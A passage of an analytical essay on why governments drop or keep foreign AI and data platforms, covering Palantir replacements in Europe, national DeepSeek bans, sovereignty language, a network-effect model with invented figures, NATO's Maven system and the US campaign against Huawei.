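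In January 2026 Palantir went to court to make *Republik* publish 23 replies to two articles. Under Swiss law, people or companies that a factual report puts in a bad light can have their own version printed, and the court does not decide which version is true. Zurich's commercial court granted one of the 23 (Handelsgericht des Kantons Zürich, 2026). *Republik* had written that Palantir originally developed its Foundry software for American counter-insurgency in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the ruling allowed the company to reply that it had built Foundry as a general-purpose product for commercial customers.

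The court rejected the other 22 requests, including the one about the army report. It treated the report's conclusion as an opinion, to which the right of reply does not apply. It also noted that Palantir did not dispute the individual criticisms or *Republik*'s account of the conclusion. That is good reason to think the magazine described the report accurately, but it does not settle whether the army was right about American access.

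Palantir had to pay 95% of the court costs and 9,900 Swiss francs towards the magazine's legal expenses, according to the International Press Institute's *Switzerland*. It decided not to appeal, Swissinfo's *Palantir accepts ruling in dispute with Swiss magazine Republik* (2026) reported. By then the suit had probably brought the assessment to many more readers. In the early weeks of the case, heise online judged that going to court had already drawn more attention than the articles could have alone, and in June the Financial Times reported the ruling in *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine*.

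### Who took notice

The clearest official reference to the Swiss assessment outside Switzerland is British. On 11 February 2026 an MP asked in a written question whether the defence secretary had discussed it with his Swiss counterpart. Luke Pollard, a junior defence minister, replied twelve days later that the two had not yet met, according to Parallel Parliament's *Palantir* (2026). Lower-level officials may have been in touch, but nothing in the answer indicates that they were.

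The British defence ministry, by contrast, decided on its current Palantir contract on 17 December 2025, nine days after *Republik*'s first article, according to Find Tender's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*, a notice on the government's procurement website. There were no competing bids. In Parliament, 37 members signed a motion, recorded in UK Parliament's *Government contract with Palantir Technologies* (2026), calling for more openness about how the ministry had made the decision. The Swiss findings did not stop the contract, but this is a weak test of learning, because officials must have done most of the work on it before the findings came out.

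The German case fits this view only in part. Germany's armed forces ruled out Palantir less than five months after *Republik* published, and like the Swiss, they wanted to keep control of national data. But Vice Admiral Daum objected to suppliers' staff, whereas the Swiss were chiefly worried about American intelligence agencies. Fichter and colleagues also note that the Swiss army staff's criticisms closely matched what privacy campaigners in Germany were already saying. The Swiss may have learned from the German debate, or both countries may have drawn on the same public criticism, and the order of the two decisions doesn't show which.

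Dutch ministers had to respond to France's decision to drop Palantir before that decision had produced any results. Dassen, a member of parliament for the Volt party, put written questions to the government about the news that France would stop using Palantir for intelligence. The government replied on behalf of several ministries on 1 September, in Rijksoverheid's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Palantir* (2026).

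Dassen had already proposed a motion on 2 July asking the government to end all use of Palantir within two years and switch to a European alternative. *Motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026) gives two reasons, that the Dutch government had itself begun a phase-out and that its forces also used the company's software within NATO, but neither is a lesson from another country's experience.

Bowman told Swissinfo that Palantir was under pressure and that "this is impacting business". But that pressure could come from customers who fear bad publicity as easily as from customers who have studied the evidence. The Swiss health office's press staff, for instance, worried about how a contract would look.

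### The shortage of completed replacements

The main difficulty for the learning view is that governments have had so little experience to learn from. No replacement of Palantir's software is known to be complete, so nobody has the kind of evidence that raised the estimate from 30% to 53%. A full assessment of France's ArgonOS may be two or more years away.

Governments that cared mainly about results would have good reason to wait. The Dutch defence ministry, for example, could see what went wrong in the French changeover before deciding. If governments learned this way, there would be a long pause, and then many would either switch quickly or drop the idea, depending on how the French system performed. Instead, several authorities committed to switching or began looking for alternatives within a few months of one another, before any of them could have seen a result.

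However, governments cannot always wait, because contracts expire and armies need equipment by a certain date. The German armed forces want a working system in 2027, regardless of what happens in Paris. A buyer with such a deadline has to use whatever information is available, which could include another country's risk assessment, the bids in a competition or a conversation between two intelligence services. Such conversations rarely leave a public record, so private learning is hard to confirm or rule out.

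Governments can learn something from earlier moves away from other kinds of software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been moving its administration from Microsoft's office programs to open-source ones, which gives other German states an example under the same federal law. Yet Bavaria made a deal with Microsoft, without a tender, that would pay the company almost €1 billion over five years, according to the German monthly Blätter. An intelligence agency would also learn little about replacing software that joins its databases from another government's success with word processors and email.

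Experience of using Palantir is much easier to find than experience of dropping it, and it favours staying. Some Polish experts gave weight to the software's combat record in Ukraine before their government signed. Poland's purchase is therefore at least as plausible an example of learning from results as any of the exits.

The learning view explains refusals better than removals. A government with no Palantir system only has to decide that the risks of starting are too high, and a document like the Swiss report could be enough for that. It does not need to know whether a replacement can take over ten years of records. The French handover will be the first real test of the view for governments that already depend on the software. If ArgonOS fails and other agencies keep leaving Palantir at the same rate, they will not have been learning from France's experience.

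## The view that governments copy what their peers consider proper

Policies sometimes spread before anyone knows whether they work. Sociologists explain this as emulation, in which a government adopts a policy because it wants other governments, experts and voters to regard it as a responsible state. Such a government would follow others even if their choices gave it no evidence about which choice is right, unlike a government in an informational cascade.

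*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), a review of the research, describes a school of thought in which communities of experts and international organisations define what a responsible state does. For foreign AI platforms, data protection regulators, national cybersecurity agencies and the European Commission are the most likely to play this role. They can name the problem, set a standard measure against it and provide the words to justify that measure. Ministers who depart from this approach then have more to explain than those who follow it.

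If exits spread this way, they would move quickly among countries that see each other as peers, because governments would not wait for results. Official texts would resemble one another, since governments would copy the justification along with the policy. These texts would cite principles and what other governments had done, but seldom how well the policy had worked elsewhere. Some governments would also act where the problem is small, because banning a product that hardly anyone uses can still earn approval.

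### The DeepSeek bans

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its app was the most downloaded on Apple's American store. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China, and gave it 20 days to answer, according to Garante privacy's *AI* (2025). DeepSeek replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found that Italians could still use the website, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data. Some press accounts, such as *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek* (Lim, 2025), date the block to 28 January, but the regulator had only sent questions by then.

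Governments in Asia and Australia acted within a week of the Italian order, and others followed over the next year and a half. Insurance Journal (2026) published a Reuters list of many of these measures.

| Authority | Date | Measure | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection regulator | 30 January 2025 | Nationwide block | Breaches of European data protection law |
| Taiwan's digital ministry, then its premier | 31 January and 3 February 2025 | Ban in government agencies | Chinese product; risk of leaks |
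| Australia's home affairs department | 4 February 2025 | Removal from government systems | Data exposed to a foreign government's orders |
| South Korean ministries and police | By 6 February 2025 | Block on work computers | Security; collection of user data |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | Mid-February 2025 | New downloads suspended until late April | Breaches of privacy rules |
| Czech government | 9 July 2025 | Ban in public administration | Data security |
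| Dutch government | Confirmed late July 2025 | Ban for civil servants | Policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes |
| Belgian federal government | Announced September 2025 | Removal from work devices | Prevention, after a cybersecurity analysis |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Late July 2026, public on 19 October | Ban in federal civilian agencies | Data transfers to China; malware |

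The early bans spread fast, but the governments were not all copying Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was enforcing a law on behalf of everyone in the country. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists specific breaches, including a privacy policy available only in English and the lack of a representative in the European Union. Most of the other governments were restricting what their own officials could use, and gave security as the reason.

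Governments also relied on rules they already had. Taiwan applied 2019 principles on products that endanger national cybersecurity, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the premier added concerns about copyright, censorship and biased training data, but that public universities and research institutes could still use DeepSeek with approval. Italy had a precedent from 2023, when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT.

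Australia adapted its earlier ban on TikTok when it banned DeepSeek from government devices. The government justified the TikTok ban in 2023 by citing the app's data collection and its exposure to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia bans TikTok on government devices* (2023). The direction on DeepSeek used the same phrase but no longer let agencies get an exemption for an ordinary business reason, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. Seventeen days later, the Department of Home Affairs issued the same kind of direction against the Russian software company Kaspersky, as recorded in its *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*.

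A government with a template for risky foreign apps can act within days without looking abroad, so the speed of the DeepSeek bans is weaker evidence of emulation. If there was emulation, some of it may have happened earlier, when governments were deciding what to do about TikTok. *Governing Chinese technologies* (2024) traces the scrutiny of TikTok in the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union to the same worries about privacy, foreign interference and cybersecurity.

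### Signs of copying

Some of the wording is similar because a state was following its own federal government. The Western Australian government wrote in *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) that its rules aligned with the federal direction. This tells us little about influence between countries.

It is more surprising that the Czech Republic's wording matches that of Victoria, another Australian state. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* covers DeepSeek's "products, applications, solutions, websites and web services" and those of any predecessor, successor, parent, subsidiary or affiliate. The English version of *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), issued by the Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB, uses the same five terms in the same order and the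 same list of related companies. Both governments also exempted open models that run locally and whose code outsiders can inspect.

Together, the five terms and the exemption suggest that one office copied the other or that both worked from the same earlier text, although lawyers everywhere write lists of parents and subsidiaries. That would show that legal wording spreads between governments, but not that the Czech government would have tolerated DeepSeek if it had seen no foreign example.

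NÚKIB did cite foreign examples. It counted ten countries and territories that had acted against DeepSeek by 4 April 2025, and thought it "almost certain" that others would follow. It argued that such a varied group could not be acting out of shared culture or geography, so its members must have identified the risk objectively. But that follows only if the ten decided independently, which is the problem Galton raised about marriage customs. The count was also generous, because it included India, whose finance ministry had told staff to avoid ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek.

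The Czech warning is still the clearest case here of one government using others' decisions as a reason for its own. It fits emulation, but it could also be cautious learning, in which an agency treats its peers' judgement as evidence. One of the warning's more than two dozen paragraphs appeals to other countries' decisions. The rest deal with Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the intelligence services, a Chinese hacking campaign against the Czech foreign ministry, and flaws in the app. The iPhone version sent some data unencrypted, and within days of R1's release security analysts found an open database containing users' chat histories and secret keys.

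Governments had reasons to worry about DeepSeek that did not depend on what their peers thought, though they acted on incomplete evidence. South Korea's ministries, for example, blocked the app more than two months before the country's privacy regulator published its findings on data transfers. The findings later supported the concern. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts and device data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent.

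Expert networks spread a common response among Europe's data protection regulators. Ireland's regulator questioned DeepSeek one day after Italy's did, and inquiries followed in eleven more countries (Christakis and Raj, *DeepSeek One Year Later*, 2026). The European Data Protection Board, which brings the regulators together, widened its ChatGPT task force to coordinate the work. But all these regulators enforce the same law, so they would probably have asked similar questions anyway. The inquiries also generally didn't lead to nationwide blocks like Italy's. Germany, for instance, asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores.

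Device bans were most common among American allies. Besides the United States, Christakis and Raj list Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic. Emulation could explain this pattern if allies care most about one another's approval, but so could a shared fear of Chinese espionage. In The News' *What's going on with DeepSeek bans*, Vladimir Tikhonov, a professor of Korean studies, saw South Korea's decision as reflecting both genuine concern and a "knee-jerk" tendency to follow Washington. However, Washington had no general ban to copy at that point. NASA and the US Navy had blocked DeepSeek, but the order to civilian agencies came almost eighteen months later, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

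### Why cheap bans are weak evidence

Few agencies relied on DeepSeek in February 2025, because R1 was only weeks old. A ban therefore required little more than an instruction to staff and some changes to network filters. Several governments acted before anything had gone wrong. *Warning* (2025), by the Czech university security team CSIRT-MU, describes NÚKIB's warning as precautionary rather than a response to a particular incident, and Euractiv's *Belgium bans China's DeepSeek from government devices* calls the Belgian ban preventive.

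Emulation predicts action against small problems, but so does ordinary caution when action is cheap. Let p be the chance that officials' use of the product leads to a serious leak, L the loss from such a leak, S the value of the approval that a ban earns, and c the cost of the ban. A government gains from banning the product if

p × L + S > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of a leak that would cost €10 million. The ban is then worth up to €100,000 even if S is zero. When c is close to zero, a government that cares only about security and one that cares a great deal about its reputation will both ban the product, so we can learn almost nothing about S from the decision.

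A costly exit, such as replacing an intelligence agency's data-analysis platform, would be more informative, because approval from other governments might then decide the outcome. Removing DeepSeek may also have become more expensive since early 2025. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the American order extends to other companies' products built on DeepSeek, which are hard to track. NÚKIB had already warned in 2025 that users may not realise that an application passes their data to DeepSeek.

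### From cost to sovereignty

Governments have been leaving other foreign software for much longer, and their stated reasons have changed. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) collects 22 decisions by European public bodies between 2005 and 2025 to move away from market-leading software, and records the motives and proposed replacement for each. Most involve office programs or operating systems, and none involves a data-analysis platform like Palantir's, but they show how governments justify dropping a dominant supplier.

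The French Gendarmerie, a national police force, cited cost when it switched to the free office suite OpenOffice in 2005. In 2012, Leipzig and Toulouse cited lock-in. By 2025, Denmark's digital ministry was citing sovereignty, and the cities of Copenhagen and Aarhus also cited uncertainty about the American administration. The counts below come from the motives in Sarkar's table and omit the less common ones. A decision can appear in more than one row.

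| Stated motive | 2005–2018 (15 decisions) | 2020–2025 (7 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 3 |
| Lock-in | 4 | 0 |
| Digital sovereignty | 1 | 6 |

Sarkar places the change around 2020 and attributes it to public authorities adopting language that international bodies had supplied, which fits the emulation view well. In February of that year, the European Commission published a digital strategy that defined technological sovereignty, and in July a European Parliament briefing used "digital sovereignty" in its title.

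The timing is less exact than this suggests. Sarkar lists only two decisions between 2018 and 2024. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein cited sovereignty in 2020, but Dortmund did not in 2021. The other five recent decisions date from 2024 and 2025, so the change could have come several years after the Commission's strategy, when governments also had the war in Ukraine and worse relations with Washington to consider. The idea also did not start in Brussels, since Barcelona had written of "technological sovereignty" in 2016.

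Sarkar's search method also limits what the counts can show. From June to December 2025, Sarkar searched the web and several specialist sites, followed links between reports, and traced press stories to official documents where possible. Sarkar looked for important and varied cases, not a representative sample. Several of the sites, including those of the Free Software Foundation Europe and the Document Foundation, the organisation behind LibreOffice, promote free software and are more likely to report a switch to it. Decisions without English documentation were easier to miss.

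The list also leaves out governments that considered switching but stayed, so it cannot show whether talk of sovereignty made an exit more likely. Its 22 entries cover fewer than 22 separate switches, because the Gendarmerie, Barcelona and Schleswig-Holstein each appear twice and the Dutch entry is a set of parliamentary motions.

Sarkar interprets the change using the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between actions people take to reach a definite end and actions they value for their own sake. On this reading, saving money belongs to the first kind and pursuing sovereignty largely to the second. That division seems too neat, because a government that fears losing access to its software during a dispute with Washington has a practical aim, even if the danger is hard to measure.

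### Borrowed words

Governments' official reasons may not be their real ones. Sarkar acknowledges that after 2020 governments could have merely relabelled their old concerns about cost and lock-in as sovereignty. The cases show signs of this. Three of the six recent decisions that cite sovereignty also cite cost, and the Danish ministry explained its concern for sovereignty partly by the vulnerability that lock-in creates.

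Defenders of the emulation view can reply that borrowed language is evidence of emulation. Officials who want to save money have no need to mention sovereignty unless they expect colleagues, voters or other governments to approve of it. If they all choose the same word, they must share some idea of which reasons are acceptable.

The reply explains the language but not necessarily the decision. If a city would have left Microsoft to save money anyway, it has copied only the justification, and another government's exit did not make its own more likely. The language could still affect decisions indirectly. A proposal that had failed because of its cost might pass once supporters could present it as a matter of sovereignty, because opponents would then have to defend dependence on a foreign supplier. To show this, a researcher would need records of the same proposal from before and after the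 language changed, which Sarkar's public documents do not provide.

There is some evidence that people are receptive to the appeal to sovereignty. Sarkar also analysed 763 comments from Hacker News, an online forum popular with software developers, and found that some people would accept worse software if it was European, an attitude Sarkar calls "digital patriotism". But people who comment on such a forum are unusually interested in software, and a developer risks much less by using a clumsy email program than an army does by using a poor battlefield system.

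Governments also use the language of sovereignty when they keep or buy foreign products. Poland's defence minister, for example, promised national control while buying from Palantir. American suppliers and their partners use the term too. Microsoft launched its Cloud for Sovereignty in 2022, and in 2025 OpenAI's partners described a planned Norwegian data centre as "sovereign" infrastructure. The spread of the word therefore does little to predict which governments will leave. A very costly exit by a government whose own experts had judged the risk to be small would be much better evidence of emulation, but no exit from Palantir is known to fit that description.

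## The view that shared systems and industrial rivalry move governments together

One government's exit from a foreign AI platform can also change other governments' incentives to leave, even if they learn nothing from it and do not care about its approval. Political scientists call this mechanism competition. With AI platforms it takes two forms, which can conflict. Industrial rivalry gives each government a reason to build up its own supplier before a neighbour's takes the market, while network effects give it a reason to use whatever its allies use.

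### The race to have a supplier

Data-analysis software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. A company that wins a large customer early can spread its costs over later sales and show other buyers a working installation. If France pays a French company to replace Palantir, German ministers have less time to prepare a German company before the French one bids for their contracts. Dropping Palantir to fund a domestic supplier then becomes more urgent for them, whether or not anyone yet knows how well the French software works.

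Politicians talk as if they were in such a race. At a summit in November 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron complained that only the EU does not favour its own companies, and said that buyers should choose European products wherever they exist, according to heise's *Sovereignty Summit*. Digital Today reports that Britain has decided to put £500 million into a domestic AI organisation. According to The Star, Bloomberg analyst Mandeep Singh told clients in July 2026 that guaranteed demand under a "Buy European" framework might be the EU's most powerful tool for achieving software independence.

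The best evidence of rivalry between two particular governments is in internal German notes on Arcadia, the French battlefield system. According to The Next Web, the notes include an objection that Arcadia's technology comes only from French defence companies, listed as Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus (which also has large operations in Germany). They also include a warning that working with Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts to build a sovereign data-integration platform". The French military has started pitching Arcadia to allies.

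But the notes came to light in September, months after the German armed forces had ruled out Palantir. They are better evidence of why Germany wants its own replacement than of why it decided to replace Palantir at all. A government set on protecting its own industry would also be unlikely to let its domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, choose a French product, as it reportedly did. North Rhine-Westphalia's choice of Celonis, a German company, fits the rivalry account better, although the state could have made that choice without any rivalry with France.

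### Why a group may stay too long, or leave too fast

The theory of the network effect is more developed. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied goods that are worth more to each user when others have compatible ones. Because a move to a new standard takes time, early movers have few others to exchange with and are hurt most by incompatibility. Everyone may therefore wait, even if all of them would be better off on the new standard. The paper calls this "excess inertia".

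They also found the opposite problem, "excess momentum", in which a group can switch to a new standard when it would have done better to stay with the old one. This happens because buyers who choose the new standard ignore the existing users they leave stranded. Existing users in the model cannot switch, but a government can if it pays the switching cost, so a stranded government will probably follow the others.

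Together, the two results mean that a long period without exits is little evidence of how content the users are. They may all be waiting for someone else to leave first, and a few departures can then quickly set off the rest.

### An example with ten governments

As an example with invented figures, suppose ten governments use the same American platform and one European replacement comes on the market. Each government gains 1 unit of value for every partner that uses the same platform. The American product is better by 3 units, and a government loses 2 units by switching.

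Let k be the number of other governments that have already left. A government that stays has 9 − k partners, and one that leaves has k, so their payoffs are

Stay: 3 + (9 − k) = 12 − k

Leave: k − 2

Leaving is better when k − 2 > 12 − k, or k > 7. A government therefore leaves only after eight others have left. When seven have left, both choices are worth 5, so it has no reason to leave.

Now suppose that each government also values sovereignty at 4 units, which it gains by leaving. The condition becomes k − 2 + 4 > 12 − k, or k > 5, so six earlier exits are enough. If switching is free as well, it becomes k + 4 > 12 − k, or k > 4, and five are enough. More generally, with a for the incumbent's advantage, s for the switching cost and v for the value of sovereignty, a government leaves when

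k > (9 + a + s − v) / 2

The ten governments can settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them. If all ten stay, each gets 12. If all ten leave, each gets 7 in the original case, 11 once sovereignty counts, and 13 once switching is free too. Only in the last case would they gain by leaving together, but a government that left alone would fall from 12 to 4, so all ten may stay, which is called excess inertia. In the middle case, if six governments left for any reason, the other four would follow and all ten would end up with 11 instead of 12, which is called excess momentum.

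The example does not explain where the first five or six exits come from. With a switching cost of 2, a government would go first only if it valued sovereignty at more than 14. But real governments differ, and some share very little through the platform. An agency that shares nothing would leave whenever it valued sovereignty at more than 5, the sum of lost performance and switching cost, regardless of how many other governments had left.

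The decisions about Palantir roughly follow this division. According to press reports, the authorities that have picked a replacement are two domestic intelligence agencies and a state police force. Defence ministries have been slower to leave. Poland's was still evaluating European rivals in June but signed a contract for Palantir's software in November, as Jones reported. Britain's kept the software, and the Dutch ministry is still looking for an alternative. Germany's armed forces refused it, but had no Palantir system in that project to leave. One would expect this pattern if armies gain more than police forces from using the same system as their allies, but also if European battlefield software is further behind. There are too few cases to distinguish between these explanations.

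### NATO's Maven Smart System

NATO's purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System is the clearest source of a network effect. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) describes the product as a "common data-enabled warfighting capability". According to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, the allies agreed to buy the system without competing bids, and an official at NATO's military headquarters said it was already in use in nine member countries. Existing use among the allies was therefore part of the case for Maven before NATO bought it.

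Maven connects command systems that could not previously share data. Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that it reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 and may now run on NATO's classified network, with more headquarters due to receive it. It has more than 10,000 users. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who leads the AI work on the project, said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that the team wants to offer its data layer to the rest of the alliance, "because more interoperable data means better results". Each member that accepts makes it harder for the others to use something else.

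A shared headquarters also matters more than an ordinary partner because every member has to exchange data with it. If NATO's command counts as three partners in the ten-government example and stays on Maven, a government that values sovereignty at 4 and pays 2 to switch will wait until seven governments have left instead of six.

Britain's defence contract with Palantir involves both kinds of compatibility. The notice on Find a Tender requires the software to work with allies' Palantir systems, which reflects a network effect. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*, the defence minister Luke Pollard gave two legal grounds for awarding the contract without competition, that no reasonable alternative existed and that a new supplier's product would be different from, or incompatible with, what the ministry already had. The second ground describes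 a switching cost, so leaving Palantir would be expensive for Britain even if every other ally had already left.

However, the compatible systems that allies need do not have to come from one company. NATO also uses SitaWare, a land command system from the Danish company Systematic, which it declared ready for initial use in June 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability for land command and control*. Maven follows two NATO standards, one for security labels and one for attaching them to data, according to a post by the officer in charge of the project, quoted in Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Another supplier's software could read the same labels, but it could not automatically run the more than 50 applications that the NATO team built on Maven in 2025. Shared labels also do not ensure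 that two systems describe a tank or a drone in the same way.

France is relying on this kind of compatibility. Its armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the Senate in June that Arcadia would be an alternative to Maven that met NATO standards and worked alongside other systems. The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* quotes Bruno de San Nicola, a French colonel at NATO, describing Maven and France's existing military data platform, Artemis, as "complementary". The head of the German army, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, was more cautious. His questions included whether different platforms could work together, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of a November 2026 Reuters report.

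If platforms were fully compatible, each government in the ten-government example would have nine partners on any platform, so other governments' choices would no longer affect its own. A government that valued sovereignty at 4 would leave even if no other did, provided switching were free. If switching cost 2, it would stay even after all the others had left. Common standards therefore make it easier for a willing government to leave first, but they also remove the pressure on the rest to follow.

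### ChapsVision's move into Germany

ChapsVision has done more than any other European company to use a contract with one government to win contracts with others. Its chief executive, Silvano Sansoni, told Bloomberg that the company's French contracts would speed up its talks with governments across Europe, that Germany was its main focus, and that it aimed to be "a European champion". Intelligence Online judged in *ChapsVision signe à Berlin* (2026) that the reported German contract could start a European consolidation against Palantir.

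In Germany the company works with a local partner, Rola Security Solutions, according to heise's *Digital Sovereignty*. The same article cites France as a reference, stating that the DGSI was already using ArgonOS successfully. That was a month before France announced that ArgonOS would replace Palantir at the DGSI. Both accounts can be true if the agency had been using ArgonOS for smaller tasks, but then its use there is little evidence that the software can do Palantir's job.

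The German decision may influence other governments for the same reason. The chairman of the parliamentary committee that oversees German intelligence called the choice of ArgonOS a clear signal for European digital sovereignty. He added that the software still had to prove itself in use and that "performance must remain the primary criterion" (UNITED24 Media, *German intelligence chooses French AI firm over American rival for security systems*).

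If France's DGSI uses the same software as Germany's BfV, the BfV would gain through the supplier. Each contract pays for development, makes bankruptcy less likely and gives the company more experience with secret data. There is no public sign that the two agencies plan to connect their installations, so the BfV gains nothing directly, and this is not a network effect in the strict sense. If the supplier's progress cut the American product's advantage from 3 units to 1, a government that values sovereignty at 4 and pays 2 to switch would do so after five other governments had left instead of six. Part of the effect is also learning, since a new customer treats an existing one as evidence that the product works.

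### One European supplier or several

The example assumed that every government that leaves Palantir moves to the same replacement. If they split evenly between two incompatible platforms, each newcomer finds only about half as many partners, and if each government builds its own platform, it finds none. The table gives the number of governments that must already have left before another will follow.

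| Assumptions | One shared replacement | Two, split evenly | A separate one for each government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty worth 0, switching costs 2 | 8 | Never | Never |
| Sovereignty worth 4, switching costs 2 | 6 | 7 | Never |
| Sovereignty worth 4, switching free | 5 | 6 | 9 |

National suppliers thus make a general departure from the American platform much harder to start and less rewarding. If switching were free, ten governments that had 12 units each with the American platform would get 13 each by moving to one European platform, but only 4 each by building their own.

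A single supplier looks possible among intelligence agencies. The Wald Brief describes ArgonOS as the only European data-analysis platform that seems able to compete with Palantir, and Sansoni's plan to buy companies in each country would let one supplier appear local in several. The market is more divided among armed forces, where a common system would be most useful. France has Arcadia, Germany is choosing its own platform, and the Dutch expect to combine several companies' products. The Jerusalem Post reports that in November the German company Helsing presented Clarity, a military intelligence product. The French company Comand AI has signed a deal with the Swedish arms maker Saab and plans offices in Germany and Poland.

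The French and German governments have not decided whether to share one system, connect two or keep two separate. Their joint declaration of 17 July 2026 leaves all three options open, saying they will examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" that could draw on Arcadia "as well as comparable German solutions" (Bundesregierung, 2026). A less ambitious project may help more with ordinary software. Germany's digital ministry, the BMDS, lists a catalogue of sovereign alternatives for public buyers among the first tasks of a new Franco-German forum. The catalogue would at least point both countries' officials to the same products.

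Competition among several suppliers might soon leave only one. Farrell and Klemperer argue in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that competition between incompatible networks is unstable at first and later "tips" to monopoly, after which new companies find it hard to enter. If European governments left Palantir for one dominant French supplier, they could be locked in again, which is roughly what German officials fear. But defence ministries can keep a national supplier alive with public money long after ordinary customers would have abandoned it, so the market may never tip. Governments also find it hard to share a system. The fighter-jet part of the joint French, German and Spanish air combat programme collapsed this year after years of disputes between the companies involved. Farrell and Klemperer favour public policy that promotes compatibility, which would have the advantage that European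 governments would not first have to agree on one supplier.

### The military cost of buying only European

Critics of the exits say the focus on suppliers neglects what the software is for. Richard Barrons, the retired British general, warned that a country that excludes Palantir will deny itself "world-leading capabilities". According to an analysis cited by Semafor, European products are inferior, and buying only European would leave the continent behind in military and cybersecurity uses.

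An exit would hurt the countries that stay as well as the one that leaves. In the ten-government example, the first exit takes 1 unit from each of the nine remaining governments, and the departing government has no reason to count those 9 units in its own decision. An ally could therefore reasonably object to an exit even if the departing country thought it worthwhile. The objection weakens as systems become compatible, and it hardly applies to a police force whose data no ally uses.

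Supporters of European suppliers reply that the suppliers' products will stay behind as long as governments refuse to buy them. Loïc Mougeolle, Comand AI's chief executive, said that a country misses an opportunity each time it uses a non-European product. Stanislaw Kastory, an investor in the sector, said that European alternatives need time to develop. Both have money at stake, but their argument is sound for software that improves through use with real military data. It is weaker for a country near Russia, which cannot assume it will have several peaceful years to put up with a worse system. Guaranteed orders could also make suppliers less eager to improve their products.

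A government can support a European competitor without excluding Palantir. As de San Nicola's description of Maven and Artemis implies, it can run an American system now and pay for a European one alongside it, though it then pays twice and may keep postponing the switch. Germany has taken the riskier course by leaving Palantir off its shortlist. Helsing says it could supply an early version of Clarity within months to the German brigade in Lithuania, one of the units most likely to face Russian forces in a war. If Germany accepts, that brigade will be among the first to learn how well a European system exchanges data with a NATO command that runs on Maven.

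## The view that powerful states push others to drop or keep a platform

In the mechanisms described so far, governments influence one another roughly as equals. Coercion comes from a stronger state and can be hard or soft. In hard coercion, the stronger state attaches a stated penalty or reward to a particular choice. For example, a minister might warn that an ally will lose access to intelligence if it buys from the wrong company. Soft coercion needs no stated condition. A government that relies on a stronger one for its defence may avoid a supplier because it expects the stronger one to disapprove, or because it has come to share the stronger one's view of the danger.

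Hard coercion usually leaves some record, such as a speech or a leaked cable. Soft coercion may leave only a pattern in which the most dependent governments most often choose what the powerful state prefers. Either kind can look like diffusion between allies. If Washington persuades ten allies one at a time, they make similar decisions even though none of them has influenced another.

### The campaign against Huawei

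The best-measured case is the American campaign to keep Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, out of other countries' 5G mobile networks. Huawei's equipment is not an AI platform, but it raised similar worries. A mobile network needs regular maintenance, usually by its supplier, so a government still depends on that company after the purchase.

President Trump effectively barred Huawei from American 5G networks in May 2019, and American officials toured the world urging other governments to exclude it too. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that countries using Huawei equipment could lose intelligence sharing and military ties with the United States. *The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) used news reports to sort 70 states from the top third of the world's economies into four groups, based on their positions on Huawei as of 15 October 2021.

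| Group | Stance on Huawei's 5G equipment | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full use without apparent restrictions | 18 | Hungary, Qatar, Switzerland |
| 2 | Open approach, with future use likely | 23 | Brazil, South Korea, Turkey |
| 3 | Considerable restrictions, or operators that avoid Huawei | 23 | France, Germany, Netherlands |
| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Australia, Japan, Poland |

They analysed the groups with ordered logit, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them. It assumes that each state has a hidden level of hostility to Huawei, y, which depends on measurable factors and on chance:

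y = b₁ × alliance + b₂ × troops + b₃ × arms + chance

A state belongs to group 4 if y is above the highest of three thresholds, to group 3 if y is between the highest and middle thresholds, and so on. The method finds the weights (b₁, b₂ and b₃) and thresholds that best fit the data, which for this model covered 68 of the 70 states. It can then predict how likely a state is to fall into each group when one factor changes and the others stay at their averages.

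| Tie to the United States | Predicted chance of full use | Predicted chance of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| Alliance | 20.4% | 6.0% |
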